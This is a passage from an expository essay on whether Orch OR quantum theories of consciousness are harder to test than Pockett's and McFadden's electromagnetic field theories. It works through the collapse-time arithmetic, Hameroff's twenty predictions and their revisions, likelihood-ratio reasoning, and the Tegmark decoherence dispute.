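# Are Quantum Theories of Consciousness Easier or Harder to Test Than Electromagnetic Field Theories?

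## The two kinds of theory and what it takes to test them

Quantum theories and electromagnetic field theories of consciousness each propose a physical basis for experience. Most neuroscientists look for that basis in the signaling between neurons, brain cells that pass chemical signals to one another at junctions called synapses. Quantum theorists look for it in states of matter that only quantum mechanics describes, and the best known of them look inside the neuron. Field theorists look for it in the electromagnetic field that active neurons produce around themselves. Both are minority views. Which is easier to test depends on what each claims and what counts as a test.

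### Experience and its stand-ins

"Consciousness" here means experience, such as the taste of coffee or the ache of a tooth. *The Electromagnetic Field Theory of Consciousness* (Pockett, 2012) uses a working definition from the philosopher John Searle, which covers the states of awareness that begin when a person wakes from dreamless sleep and continue until that person falls asleep again or otherwise becomes unconscious. Consciousness differs from intelligence, since people decode the grammar of a sentence without being aware of doing so, and they can feel pain without solving any problem. It also differs from wakefulness, since dreamers have experiences while asleep, and some patients with severe brain damage open their eyes every morning but show no sign of experiencing anything.

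Experience is also private. As Pockett remarks, nobody can be certain that it exists in anyone else, and Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, list the difficulty of getting objective and reliable data about it as one of the field's main obstacles. Researchers work around this by asking human subjects what they experience. McFadden (2020), in *Integrating information in the brain's EM field*, treats subjective reports as the thing to explain, so information in the brain counts as conscious if it correlates with what the subject reports. But reporting is also a brain process. Pockett (2017), in *Consciousness Is a Thing, Not a Process*, cites experiments in which most frontal activity disappeared once subjects no longer had to report what they saw. A brain process that correlates with reports may therefore be part of reporting rather than of experience.

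Animals can't report whether they are conscious, so experimenters use proxies. The usual one in rodents is loss of the righting reflex, meaning that an anesthetized animal laid on its back no longer turns over, but this is a rough measure. Gao and Calderon (2020), in *Robust alternative to the righting reflex to assess arousal in rodents*, recorded from the motor cortex of mice as they recovered from anesthesia or an insulin-induced coma. In 13 animals, the first five rightings all came while fast cortical activity (40 to 150 cycles per second) was still weaker than in awake mice. After turning over, the animals lay flat, unable to support their own weight. Gao and Calderon also cite earlier work in which the reflex survived the loss of the forebrain. Vincent, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Return of the Righting Reflex Does Not Portend Recovery of Cognitive Function*, reached a similar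 conclusion with rats trained to pick out a signal on a five-windowed touchscreen for food.

Neither team could observe the animals' experience, so they compared one proxy with another. They studied the return of the reflex, whereas anesthetic experiments on quantum theories often time its loss. Because the reflex can work without a forebrain, it is a loose proxy for experience, and any result that relies on it is equally weak evidence about experience.

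### Orch OR, and the theories of Pockett and McFadden

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose and the anesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff developed orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. In *Consciousness in the universe* (2014), they place the decisive events in microtubules, hollow tubes about 25 nanometers across that give a cell its shape and serve as tracks for its cargo. Microtubules are made of the protein tubulin, and a neuron contains about a billion copies of it. In their account, tubulins in many microtubules enter a joint quantum state while the neuron gathers its inputs. The state then collapses by itself after a time that depends on gravity. Each collapse is a moment of experience, and its outcome helps decide whether the neuron fires. Hameroff recalls that Penrose already had the idea of collapse but lacked a place for it in the brain, and that microtubules seemed to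 fit. Penrose could therefore be right about collapse even if Hameroff is wrong about microtubules. Other quantum theories place the crucial events elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Approaches to Consciousness* (2004) describes a theory by Friedrich Beck and John Eccles that concerns the release of chemical transmitter at synapses, so evidence about microtubules would not test it.

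Susan Pockett of the University of Auckland and Johnjoe McFadden of the University of Surrey published similar electromagnetic field theories of consciousness in 2000. Pockett holds that a conscious experience is identical with a certain spatial pattern in the brain's electromagnetic field. McFadden's conscious electromagnetic information (cemi) field theory also places experience in the field, but he adds that the field influences neurons and therefore behavior. Pockett disagrees, because in her theory the conscious patterns exist only within a few millimeters of the neurons that generate them, too far away to affect the cells that drive the muscles. She concludes that consciousness does not directly cause voluntary action.

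### Superposition, collapse and decoherence

A superposition is a quantum state that combines several alternatives, such as two positions of one object. The alternatives interfere, reinforcing each other in some places and cancelling in others, which wouldn't happen if the object had a single position that we simply didn't know. Pedalino, Ramírez-Galindo and colleagues (2025), in *Probing quantum mechanics using nanoparticle Schrödinger cats*, showed this interference with clusters of 5,000 to 10,000 sodium atoms, about 8 nanometers wide. They sent the clusters through three gratings of ultraviolet light, spaced almost a meter apart. As they moved the last grating sideways, the number of clusters that got through rose and fell in a regular pattern. Ordinary particles could also produce such a pattern, so the team varied the laser power in the middle grating. The pattern's contrast followed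 the quantum prediction and departed from the classical one. Each cluster was heavier than an antibody molecule, and its quantum state had spread over more than ten times its diameter.

A measurement nevertheless finds a particle in one place. Textbook quantum mechanics explains this with a separate rule that the state collapses to one of the alternatives when measured. Physicists disagree about whether collapse is a real event. Penrose thinks it is. In his account, called objective reduction, a superposition of two arrangements of mass is unstable and collapses on its own, without a measuring device.

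Decoherence is different from collapse. An object that collides with gas molecules or gives off heat leaves traces of its position in its surroundings. As these traces accumulate, the alternatives stop interfering, but none is selected over the others. The sodium clusters flew through an ultra-high vacuum to limit decoherence. *Decoherence, the measurement problem, and interpretations of quantum mechanics* includes warnings from several physicists against equating decoherence with collapse, which two of them, Kiefer and Joos, call "certainly unfounded". The difference is vital for Orch OR because a superposition in a microtubule has to survive decoherence in warm, crowded tissue until objective reduction ends it.

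### How neurons make a field

When a chemical transmitter reaches a synapse on a dendrite, one of a neuron's input branches, channels open and positive ions flow into the cell. The fluid just outside becomes slightly negative. Charge cannot build up inside, so an equal current leaves the neuron farther along, near the cell body, where the fluid becomes slightly positive. The neuron acts as a small dipole, a pair of opposite poles. A single dipole is weak, but the pyramidal cells of the cortex lie side by side with their long dendrites parallel, so their dipoles add up when many of their synapses act together. An electrode in the tissue records the sum as the local field potential, and one on the scalp records a blurred version, the electroencephalogram (EEG).

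Buzsáki, Anastassiou and Koch (2012), in *The origin of extracellular fields and currents*, define the electric field as the negative spatial gradient of the voltage outside the cells:

E = −∇V

The strength of the field at a point is how steeply the voltage changes around it. A dipole's voltage falls off with the square of the distance, so its field falls off with the cube. Pockett relies on this cube law to explain why her patterns reach only a short distance. The voltages are also small. *LFPy*, a paper on a program that simulates recordings of these voltages, puts the differences between points outside neurons at much less than a millivolt, about a hundredth of the voltage across a neuron's membrane.

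### Both kinds of theory are quantum, in a trivial sense

Reviewers sometimes group quantum and electromagnetic field theories together. In *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective*, Gassab, Pusuluk and colleagues (2025) treat McFadden's field theory as one of three quantum models because, as they interpret it, the field could act on cells through single photons, the quanta of light. This has some basis in McFadden's own writing, where he describes the brain's field as a superposition of trillions of photon waves and likens computing with fields to quantum computing.

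Electromagnetism is fundamentally a quantum phenomenon, but so is the chemistry of table salt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there can be no reasonable doubt that quantum events occur and have effects in the brain as they do everywhere else; the controversy is over whether they matter for the brain activity that goes with mental life. A better way to sort the theories is to ask whether each would survive if the brain's field obeyed only Maxwell's classical equations. Pockett's theory would, because the patterns it describes are in local field potentials. McFadden's main mechanism would too, because it involves a field shifting the voltage across a membrane, which opens an ion channel. Orch OR would not, because there would be no superpositions to collapse.

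The classical description of the field is the better fit here. A photon at 40 cycles per second, a typical rate for brain rhythms, carries roughly a hundred billion times less energy than the random thermal motion of a single molecule at body temperature. Any field at that frequency strong enough to move an ion channel involves so many photons that the effects of individual photons are not noticeable. The word "superposition" is also misleading here. When classical waves overlap, their values add and the field still has one definite value at each point, whereas a cluster of sodium in a quantum superposition of places has no definite position.

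### Four claims inside each theory

Orch OR and the field theories each combine several claims, and an experiment on one claim may provide little evidence about the others. Four of these claims are worth considering separately.

| Claim | Orch OR | Field theories |
|---|---|---|
| Presence: the process occurs in the living brain. | Microtubules in living neurons hold superpositions that end by objective reduction. | Active neurons surround themselves with a structured electromagnetic field. |
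| Influence: the process changes what neurons do. | The outcome of a collapse alters whether a neuron fires. | The field tips neurons that are already close to firing (McFadden, not Pockett). |
| Dependence: experience changes when the process changes and other brain activity stays the same. | A drug that disturbed only the quantum states in microtubules would alter experience. | An intervention that reshaped only the field would alter experience. |
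| Identity: the process is experience, and does not merely accompany or cause it. | Each collapse is a moment of experience. | A certain pattern in the field is an experience. |

The presence claim is settled for the field theories, at least in the general form given here, because hospitals record the brain's electromagnetic field every day. For Orch OR, it is the first claim that needs proof. Field theorists disagree about the influence claim. If the brain's fields turned out not to affect neurons, McFadden's theory would be refuted but Pockett's would not. The dependence claim is hard to test because other brain activity has to stay the same. An anesthetic that binds to microtubules also binds to other proteins, and changing the brain's currents to alter its field also changes the neurons.

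Identity is the strangest of the four. Pockett argues that experiments can show a process to be necessary or sufficient for consciousness, but that it is unclear what experiment could falsify the claim that consciousness is that process. She directs this argument at theories that equate consciousness with neural processing, but it applies equally to her own theory, which equates it with field patterns. The argument is a little overstated, because if an experience is a certain process, neither can occur without the other, and one clear case of either occurring alone would refute the identity. Pockett herself reasons this way about attention, since people can attend to a spot where nothing appears and experience nothing there. But experiments cannot distinguish a process that is consciousness from one that is perfectly correlated with it.

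### When a result counts for or against a theory

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed in the 1930s that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. No observation would contradict the claim that quantum processes somehow matter for experience. By contrast, the claim that superpositions of tubulin last longer than a thousandth of a second in a living neuron is falsifiable, whether or not anyone can yet check it, because a shorter duration would contradict it.

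The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out a difficulty with this in 1906, and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine later generalized it. A theory T rarely yields a prediction without auxiliary assumptions A, about things such as the instruments, the drug or the proxy. If T and A together imply a result and the result fails to appear, it follows only that T or A is false, so a defender of T can always blame A. A partial remedy is to check A separately. Pedalino and colleagues had to assume values for the mass, speed and light absorption of their clusters, and they checked these by measuring how many clusters survived the middle grating at each laser power. They also had to multiply the predicted contrast by 0.78 to allow for vibration, decoherence and similar imperfections, but they applied the same factor to the quantum and classical curves, so it could not favor either.

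Falsification is all or nothing, and results seldom are. The likelihood ratio measures evidence by degrees. For a result E and a theory T it is

LR = P(E | T) / P(E | not-T)

that is, the probability of the result if the theory is true, divided by its probability if the theory is false. Multiplying the odds on the theory before the experiment by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. A ratio of 10 makes the theory's odds ten times better, a ratio of one tenth makes them ten times worse, and a ratio of 1 changes nothing. The sodium experiment contains a neat case of the last kind. With clusters several times heavier, the team saw much stronger stripes, with a contrast of 0.66 against 0.10 for the lighter ones. But at those masses the quantum and classical predictions coincide in their apparatus, and the stronger stripes are no evidence for either.

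Auxiliary assumptions enter the ratio through its numerator. Let F be the failure of a predicted effect. Then

P(F | T) = P(F | T, A) P(A | T) + P(F | T, not-A) P(not-A | T)

As an illustration with invented figures, let the failure have a probability of 0.05 if the theory and the assumption are both true, and 0.9 if either is false. If the assumption is 95 percent likely to be true, the likelihood ratio is about 0.10, and the failure is strong evidence against the theory. At 30 percent, the ratio rises to about 0.72, and the same failure is only weak evidence. It is therefore hard to find strong evidence against a theory that depends on doubtful assumptions, even if its author has stated a falsifiable prediction.

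The denominator is as much of a problem, because "not-T" stands for all the rival theories, and few researchers do the necessary work of figuring out what those theories predict. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth cite a review of experiments on theories of consciousness in general, in which only 15 percent of the experiments ended up challenging a theory and only 7 percent tested more than one.

A claim is testable in principle if some possible observation would have a likelihood ratio well away from 1. It is testable with present tools if somebody could make that observation now, and tested only once somebody has. Quantum interference has been tested and observed in sodium clusters of about 170,000 daltons (a dalton is roughly the mass of a hydrogen atom). The same apparatus could distinguish quantum from classical behavior in clusters above a million daltons if they slowed from about 160 meters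 per second to about 25, and *Reflections on future problems in cluster science* (2026) still lists quantum states in that mass range as an aim. These labels are easier to misapply in consciousness research. In 2012, Pockett counted four of her theory's seven predictions as successfully tested, but how strongly those results support her theory depends on whether people who reject it would have predicted the same four results.

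## What Orch OR predicts and how its predictions have changed

*Quantum computation in brain microtubules?* (Hameroff, 1998) listed twenty testable predictions of Orch OR. Hameroff and Penrose reviewed the list in 2014 and judged that the theory's expectations had "fared rather well so far". By then they had changed the theory and, with it, some of the predictions.

### From superposed tubulin to a firing neuron

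Some amino acids in the protein tubulin contain rings of atoms, and certain electrons are spread over each whole ring. In the 2014 version of the theory, the electrons of neighboring rings form small dipoles that point one way or the other along the microtubule. The two directions can stand for 0 and 1, so a tubulin can hold a bit. If its dipoles are in a superposition of both directions, it holds a qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit.

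An Orch OR event begins while a neuron's dendrites and cell body are gathering input from synapses. This input helps set the states of the tubulins, which is part of what "orchestrated" means in the theory's name. The tubulins then enter superposition and become entangled, so that they share one quantum state and none has a state of its own. Hameroff and Penrose suppose that this shared state extends along helical rows of tubulin and into other neurons through gap junctions, channels that join the insides of neighboring cells. As long as nothing outside disturbs the state, it changes deterministically according to Schrödinger's equation, much as in a quantum computer.

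In Orch OR, the collapse is the moment of experience. It leaves each tubulin with definite dipoles, which help decide whether the neuron fires. As support, Hameroff and Penrose cite recordings from awake animals in which the voltage that triggered a cortical neuron varied from one firing to the next, and suggest that microtubules could be responsible. But ion channels open and close partly at random, so some variation would occur anyway. Hameroff and Penrose also don't estimate how far a given set of tubulin states would shift the threshold, so they give no number that a recording could contradict.

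In textbook quantum mechanics, the outcome of a collapse is random. Penrose thinks it is selected by something non-computable, meaning that no algorithm could reproduce it. He based this on Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statements undecided. Penrose argued that human understanding goes beyond every such set of rules, and that the brain must therefore use physics that no computer could simulate. It is hard to see how an experiment could test for non-computability, because every experiment produces a finite list of outcomes, and for any finite list there is a program that prints it. None of the twenty predictions concerns non-computability.

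Hameroff and Penrose also hold that objective reduction happens everywhere, in rocks as well as brains, and that each collapse comes with "proto-conscious" experience that has no content. They count a collapse as consciousness only if it is organized and shielded from random surroundings, but they give no measure of how much organization is enough. If a physicist observed objective reduction in a crystal and no sign of experience, that would not count against the identity claim.

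### The collapse time and the number of tubulins

The quantitative core of the theory is Penrose's formula for how long a superposition lasts:

τ ≈ ħ/E_G

Here τ (tau) is the average time to collapse, and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass in the superposition. For an object in two places at once, E_G is the energy needed to pull two copies of the object apart against their gravity, starting from complete overlap. The physicist Lajos Diósi had earlier proposed a similar rule.

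Penrose's reasoning starts from general relativity, in which mass curves spacetime. A mass in two places at once would produce a combination of two slightly different spacetimes, which he thinks has no well-defined energy. He treats this combination like an unstable atomic nucleus, which decays sooner the more uncertain its energy is. The collapse time τ is only an average, so individual collapses come earlier or later. By Hameroff's 1998 estimates, an isolated atom would stay in superposition for a million years and a one-kilogram cat for 10⁻³⁷ seconds.

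For a moment of experience, Hameroff and Penrose often use 25 milliseconds, because they regard brain rhythms of about 40 cycles per second as the best measurable correlate of consciousness. The formula then gives

E_G ≈ (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ J s) / (0.025 s) ≈ 4 × 10⁻³³ J

This is about a trillion times smaller than the typical thermal energy of a molecule at body temperature. Hameroff and Penrose reply that E_G doesn't have to compete with heat, because it is an uncertainty that sets the collapse time and not an energy that pushes anything. That answers the objection that gravity is too weak to matter, although heat can still destroy the superposition by decoherence. (Their review puts E_G for this event at about 10⁻²⁹ joules. That must be a slip, since the formula would turn it into a collapse after ten microseconds.)

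How many tubulins does this take? Penrose and Hameroff worked it out in 1996, in *Orchestrated Objective Reduction of Quantum Coherence in Brain Microtubules*. They treated a tubulin as a collection of carbon nuclei, since nearly all the mass of an atom is in its nucleus. If a nucleus of mass m and radius a is in two places that don't overlap, its self-energy is roughly

E_c ≈ Gm²/a

where G is Newton's gravitational constant. With a mass of 2 × 10⁻²⁶ kilograms and a radius of 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ meters, this comes to about 10⁻⁴⁷ joules. A 25-millisecond event therefore needs some 4 × 10¹⁴ nuclei. A tubulin has the mass of about 9,000 carbon nuclei, so the answer is around 4 × 10¹⁰ tubulins. Hameroff and Penrose say 2 × 10¹⁰, and the difference comes from rounding in the 1996 paper. The number rises as the time shrinks. An event lasting half a second needs only 10⁹ tubulins, and by the same figures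 a single tubulin would take about 16 years to collapse.

The uncertainty is much larger than a factor of two. When the 1996 paper treated tubulin as a pair of smooth spheres instead, the number of tubulins needed for a half-second event rose from 10⁹ to 6 × 10¹³. The paper favored the lower number because the arrangement with the highest self-energy should dominate. But the lower number assumes that each nucleus has a sharp position, and in a warm protein nuclei jitter over distances at least a thousand times their width. The 2014 review acknowledges a "large uncertainty" about this smearing, which increases the number of tubulins the theory needs.

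The number of neurons has even less support. In 1998, Hameroff assumed 10⁷ tubulins per neuron, of which "say, 10%" took part, and arrived at 20,000 neurons. The 2014 review uses 10⁹ tubulins per neuron, of which 0.1 percent take part. The result is still 20,000 because the tubulin count and the assumed share changed by the same factor of 100 in opposite directions. The review notes that other neuroscientists have suggested groups of 10,000 to 100,000 neurons for a single conscious state, but this agreement is not evidence for Orch OR, because nobody had measured the share of tubulins involved.

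### The twenty predictions

The table sorts Hameroff's 1998 predictions by the claim they bear on, with the status that he and Penrose gave them in 2014.

| Claim | Predictions | Status in 2014 | Likely even if Orch OR is false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of quantum states (7) | Microtubules vibrate coherently at gigahertz frequencies, show phases of quantum coherence and emit coherent photons. Separated tubulins show quantum correlations, also between neurons. Tunneling occurs across gap junctions. Microtubules in the retina detect photons. | First three supported, the rest unclear or untested | Vibrations yes, quantum correlations no |
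| Presence of objective reduction (1) | Isolated superpositions collapse after ħ/E_G. | Untested | Only if Penrose is right about collapse and wrong about the brain |
| Presence of supporting structures (5) | Dendrites contain mostly one type of microtubule lattice. Gels of the protein actin surround microtubules, in cycles that match brain rhythms and depend on calcium. Gap junctions link neurons that fire together. | Gap junctions supported, lattice unclear, gels "moot" | Yes |
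| Influence (3) | The state of the cell's skeleton goes with changes at synapses, microtubule vibrations with cell activity, and stable microtubule patterns with memory. | Unclear | Yes |
| Dependence (2) | Psychoactive drugs act on microtubules. Drugs that stabilize microtubules help in Alzheimer's disease. | Supported | Yes |
| Identity, indirectly (2) | Shorter conscious events involve more brain tissue. Animals of the early Cambrian, 540 million years ago, had enough microtubules for consciousness. | Unclear | Yes, unless the first is exact |

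By this count, six predictions had some support, seven were unclear, four were untested and three no longer mattered, and Hameroff and Penrose recorded no failures.

Three of the six successes are only weak evidence for Orch OR. Microtubules have so many routine functions in neurons that drugs that affect the brain might well affect them too. In Alzheimer's disease, a protein called tau comes loose from microtubules, and a drug that stabilizes microtubules could help for entirely classical reasons. Gap junctions let electric current pass directly between cells, which is enough to synchronize them. These results are about as probable without Orch OR as with it, so their likelihood ratios are close to 1.

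The other three successes are the gigahertz vibrations, the quantum coherence and the coherent photons. The review bases all three on the same experiments, in which Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group in Japan applied alternating currents to single microtubules and found that they conducted far better at certain frequencies. The review therefore counts one line of evidence three times, and that evidence supports Orch OR only if these resonances are quantum effects, since classical structures resonate too.

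The predictions without results would count for more. Quantum correlations between microtubules in different neurons would be very surprising if Orch OR were false. Hameroff's original prediction about brain tissue is also strong. It said that the amount of tissue is inversely proportional to the duration of the preconscious processing, so halving the time would double the tissue. The 2014 review predicts more loosely that perception takes less time when more neural mass takes part, and it adds that the factor might be √2 instead of 2, because E_G depends on the square of the mass. An experimenter who found either factor, or one in between, could not tell whether the theory had passed.

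### What the revisions changed

In the 1990s version of Orch OR, a protein called tubulin switched between two shapes. Electrons in a pocket of the protein controlled the switch, so if the electrons were in superposition, the whole protein was too. The switch had to be quick and coherent. *The Penrose-Hameroff Orchestrated Objective-Reduction Proposal for Human Consciousness is Not Biologically Feasible* (2009), by Laura McKemmish, Jeffrey Reimers and colleagues, found that it was an irreversible chemical reaction rather than a vibration, so it could not serve as a qubit. The reaction splits GTP, a molecule that stores energy, and Hameroff and Penrose later agreed that driving microtubules this way would take too much energy and release too much heat.

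The same critics also disputed the theory's explanation of how coherence could last, which drew on the physicist Herbert Fröhlich's proposal that energy fed into many coupled molecules could gather in a single shared vibration. In *The revised Penrose–Hameroff orchestrated objective-reduction proposal*, Reimers, McKemmish and colleagues (2013) calculated that such a vibration would be extremely incoherent. Even its classical effects would require parts of the system to be hotter than 500 kelvin, about 230 degrees Celsius, while the rest worked at room temperature.

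In 2014, Hameroff and Penrose dropped the changes of shape from their theory. They called their earlier descriptions "admittedly, though unintentionally, misleading" and said that all their calculations had concerned dipoles. That is not quite right, because the 1996 calculation had the protein's mass move by 0.2 nanometers as it changed shape. In the revised version, an electron shifts by a nanometer and pulls nearby nuclei by 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ meters, which is 80,000 times less than the 1996 movement. The estimate of 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins stayed the same because the formula for separated nuclei does not depend on the distance between each nucleus's two positions. But a shift of 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ meters is only one nuclear radius, so the two positions overlap. The 1996 paper's equation for overlapping spheres gives about a third of the energy, so the number of tubulins would have to triple.

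The review now favors an alternative in which the dipoles are magnetic and come from electron spin, the property that makes an electron a tiny magnet. This version has a worse problem, because Penrose's formula requires displaced mass and flipping a spin does not obviously displace any. Hameroff and Penrose call its effect on the position of nuclei "less clear". Until someone works out that effect, nobody can calculate E_G or τ for this version.

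The other large revision concerns time. Keeping a superposition intact for 25 milliseconds in a warm cell is a tall order, so the 2014 review suggests that the slow rhythms of consciousness are beats. Musicians hear beats when two strings are slightly out of tune and the combined sound swells and fades. Similarly, a superposition of two states with slightly different energies E₁ and E₂ gives probabilities that rise and fall at the frequency

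f = |E₁ − E₂| / h

where h is Planck's constant. Oscillations at 10 megahertz and 10.00004 megahertz would beat 40 times per second. Hameroff and Penrose propose that the collapse leaves a classical oscillation at the beat frequency. The superposition itself might then need to last only 10⁻⁷ or even 10⁻⁸ seconds.

A shorter collapse time needs more mass, however. Scaled up from the 25-millisecond event, a collapse after 10⁻⁸ seconds needs 5 × 10¹⁶ tubulins. The review gives 10¹⁸, or every tubulin in a billion neurons, which it calls one percent of the brain. If only 0.1 percent of tubulins took part, as the review assumes for the slower events, even the smaller number would require half the brain's neurons. The example also breaks the review's condition that the superposition last much longer than one cycle of the fast oscillation. A 10-megahertz cycle takes 10⁻⁷ seconds, ten times the proposed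 collapse time.

Several smaller claims also became weaker. In the 1998 list, quantum coherence "requires" isolation by actin gels. By 2014 the gels only protected coherence, and the predictions about them were moot because Bandyopadhyay's microtubules seemed to sustain it without them. Hameroff had also predicted that dendrites in the cortex contain mostly A-lattice microtubules, in which neighboring tubulins line up in a way that suits his helical pathways. Critics pointed out that the B-lattice predominates in mouse brains. The 2014 reply was that A-lattices may be rare, may exist only briefly and in patches, and may not be strictly necessary, which almost no survey of microtubules could contradict.

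### Rescue or progress?

Scientists can reasonably change a theory after a failure. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought they may do so as long as the change leads to new predictions, some of which succeed. Hameroff and Penrose have sometimes defended Orch OR with claims that others can check. For example, critics objected that gout patients stay conscious while taking colchicine, a drug that disrupts microtubules. Hameroff and Penrose replied that colchicine does not get from the blood into the brain.

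Reimers and colleagues think the 2014 revision fails this kind of test. They say the original theory contained "a critical testable hypothesis", which they tested and found false, but that the new one offers "only a vague set of qubit possibilities". They ask for a precise description of the qubit's states and an account of how the qubits become entangled, what reads them out, and how they stay coherent for long enough. They add that the electric dipoles in the review are momentary fluctuations in the electron clouds, but a qubit needs distinct states that last.

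Hameroff and Penrose answered in *Reply to criticism of the 'Orch OR qubit'* (2014), maintaining in the subtitle that the theory "is scientifically justified". The review does describe a qubit of sorts, a row of dipoles along a helical path through the microtubule, pointing up, down or both, so the critics overstate the case if they mean that the theorists proposed nothing. But under the review's proposal, the dipoles could be electric or could come from the spins of electrons or nuclei. These options differ enormously in how much mass they move and how quickly they lose coherence, and an experiment showing that one could not work would not rule out the other two.

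The revisions removed more predictions than they added. The beat proposal could have supplied a good one, that microtubules in a waking brain oscillate at pairs of frequencies whose difference matches the brain's rhythm and shifts with it. But Hameroff and Penrose name no measured pair, and with a free choice of two frequencies one can produce any rhythm. The move to dipoles did make the theory easier to test. Hameroff had suggested in 1998 that anesthetics hinder the electrons needed for superposition. The revised theory centers on the electron rings that carry the dipoles. These rings also absorb and emit light, and Hameroff believes that anesthetics bind among them, so laboratories could look for the effect in isolated microtubules.

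### Hameroff's two falsifying results

Hameroff (2021) makes the boldest claim about Orch OR's testability in the title of his paper, *'Orch OR' is the most complete, and most easily falsifiable theory of consciousness*. Completeness and falsifiability do go together to some extent, because a theory that makes more claims can be wrong in more ways. Orch OR specifies where experience happens, how long it takes and how much matter it involves, and few rival theories specify all three. But a theory is harder to falsify when its claims are replaced after criticism, and Penrose and Hameroff have replaced several of Orch OR's specific claims in this way.

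In his *Research Overview*, Hameroff names two results that would "effectively 'falsify'" Orch OR: failing to find quantum effects in microtubules, or finding them but showing that anesthetics do not dampen them.

The first result, as worded, is very unlikely. Every protein with these rings can absorb light and re-emit some of it as fluorescence, which is a quantum process, so an experimenter is bound to find some quantum effect in microtubules. The test is serious only if "quantum effects" means superpositions that involve enough mass, for long enough, to reach Penrose's threshold. But a negative result would then be hard to establish, because the theory allows these superpositions to be rare and brief and to require a working neuron.

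The second result would do more damage. If a person lost consciousness under an anesthetic while the quantum states in their microtubules persisted and collapsed as before, the process would be occurring without the experience, and the identity claim would be false. The weakest assumption is that an optical effect in purified microtubules is this process. If anesthetics did not change one such effect, a defender could say that a different quantum state matters. If they dampened it, that would not prove much, since a molecule that lodges in a protein can change how the protein handles light for reasons unrelated to consciousness.

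If either result held up, Orch OR as Hameroff and Penrose state it would be refuted, since it needs microtubules. Penrose's idea of collapse is older than the microtubule part and would survive, and he could look for another structure in the brain. The microtubule part can also stand alone. In *On the quantum theory of consciousness*, a critic at Mapping Ignorance sees no justification for including gravitational collapse and says it distracts from the theory's more important points. Someone who thought that quantum states in microtubules produce experience without objective reduction would predict the same outcome as Hameroff in both of his tests.

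Neither test, then, provides evidence about the collapse that is supposed to be the experience, but testing prediction 18 on the 1998 list would. If physicists kept a large enough superposition isolated and it consistently lasted longer than ħ/E_G, Orch OR would be false regardless of how microtubules behave. Hameroff and Penrose suggest trying this with a crystal cube a hundredth of a millimeter across, held in two positions about one nuclear diameter apart for seconds or perhaps minutes.

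## Whether the proposed quantum states and collapses exist

Orch OR requires superpositions in living neurons to last until gravity collapses them. Nobody has observed such a superposition or such a collapse. Physicists have calculated how long the superpositions could survive, researchers have shone light on microtubules in test tubes, and a team in Italy has searched underground for radiation from collapsing quantum states.

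### Tegmark's estimate and the reply to it

The best-known calculation is in the physicist Max Tegmark's *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (1999). Tegmark first considered a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing. Firing lets about a million sodium ions into the cell, so all of them would be in two places at once, and he calculated that collisions with water and other ions would destroy the superposition in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski accepted this in their reply, *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules? Decoherence and Biological Feasibility* (2002), because Orch OR does not involve superpositions of firing. They objected to his figure of 10⁻¹³ seconds for microtubules.

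For microtubules, Tegmark left out collisions and considered only the electric force between the microtubule and the nearest ion in the surrounding fluid. If a charge in the microtubule is in two places, it pulls on the ion differently from each, and the ion's motion soon carries a trace of where the charge is. The superposition then lasts for about

τ ≈ a³√(mkT) / (N g q² s)

Here a is the distance to the ion, m the ion's mass, k Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. N is the number of elementary charges in superposition, q the size of each, g Coulomb's constant, and s the distance between the two places. The reply used a similar formula with different assumptions.

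| Assumption | Tegmark | Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski |
|---|---|---|
| What is in superposition | A "kink", a boundary between oppositely polarized stretches of microtubule | The state of a tubulin |
| Its charge | About 940 elementary charges | A dipole of 337 debye along the tube |
| Distance between the two places | At least 24 nanometers | About the width of an atomic nucleus |
| Distance to the nearest ion | About 26 nanometers | About 14 nanometers |
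| Weakening of the force by the medium | None | Tenfold |
| Coherence time | 10⁻¹³ seconds | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds |

Tegmark's figure is 250 billion times shorter than the 25 milliseconds of a typical Orch OR event, and the figure in the reply is still 250 to 2,500 times too short. To get a longer time, Hagan and his coauthors added to their model a gel of actin that would isolate whole bundles of microtubules, and arrived at 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds. The gel would have to keep stray ions more than a hundred nanometers away, yet the same paper describes a layer of ions within a nanometer of the microtubule's surface.

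In their reply to Tegmark, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński were right that his kink is not part of Orch OR. However, most of the increase in their estimated coherence time comes from making s, the distance between the superposed positions, ten million times smaller, which is hard to justify. They chose the width of a nucleus because Penrose's gravitational energy hardly grows once two copies of a nucleus no longer overlap, but decoherence keeps getting faster as the distance grows. In the version of Orch OR they were defending, tubulin's mass moved 0.2 nanometers, about 80,000 times farther, and at that distance their formula gives only 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ seconds. In the 2014 version, an electron shifts by a nanometer. For a single electron, Tegmark's formula gives about 10⁻⁹ seconds, even with the reply's values for the ion's distance and the medium.

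These times are also for one tubulin, while a 25-millisecond event needs some 2 × 10¹⁰ of them in a single shared state. If the ions near each tubulin act independently of those near the others, the coherence time falls with the square root of the number of tubulins, a factor of about 140,000. That leaves roughly 10⁻¹⁴ seconds at best, which is less than Tegmark's original estimate. The faster collapses that Hameroff and Penrose proposed in 2014 don't help, because they need even more tubulins, and a larger shared state decoheres sooner. The formula is crude and any of these figures could be off by a factor of a hundred, but the gap between 10⁻¹⁴ seconds and 25 milliseconds is far larger than that.

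One of the reply's two objections to the formula itself is that it predicts shorter coherence at lower temperatures, contrary to all experience with quantum devices. It does so because Tegmark assumed, in Orch OR's favor, that the ion had the smallest uncertainty in position that quantum mechanics allows, and this minimum grows as the temperature falls. A real ion in warm fluid has a much less certain position, so the formula overstates the coherence time at body temperature. *Quantum Models of Mind* (2004) also found a mistake about temperature in Hameroff and Tuszynski's criticism.

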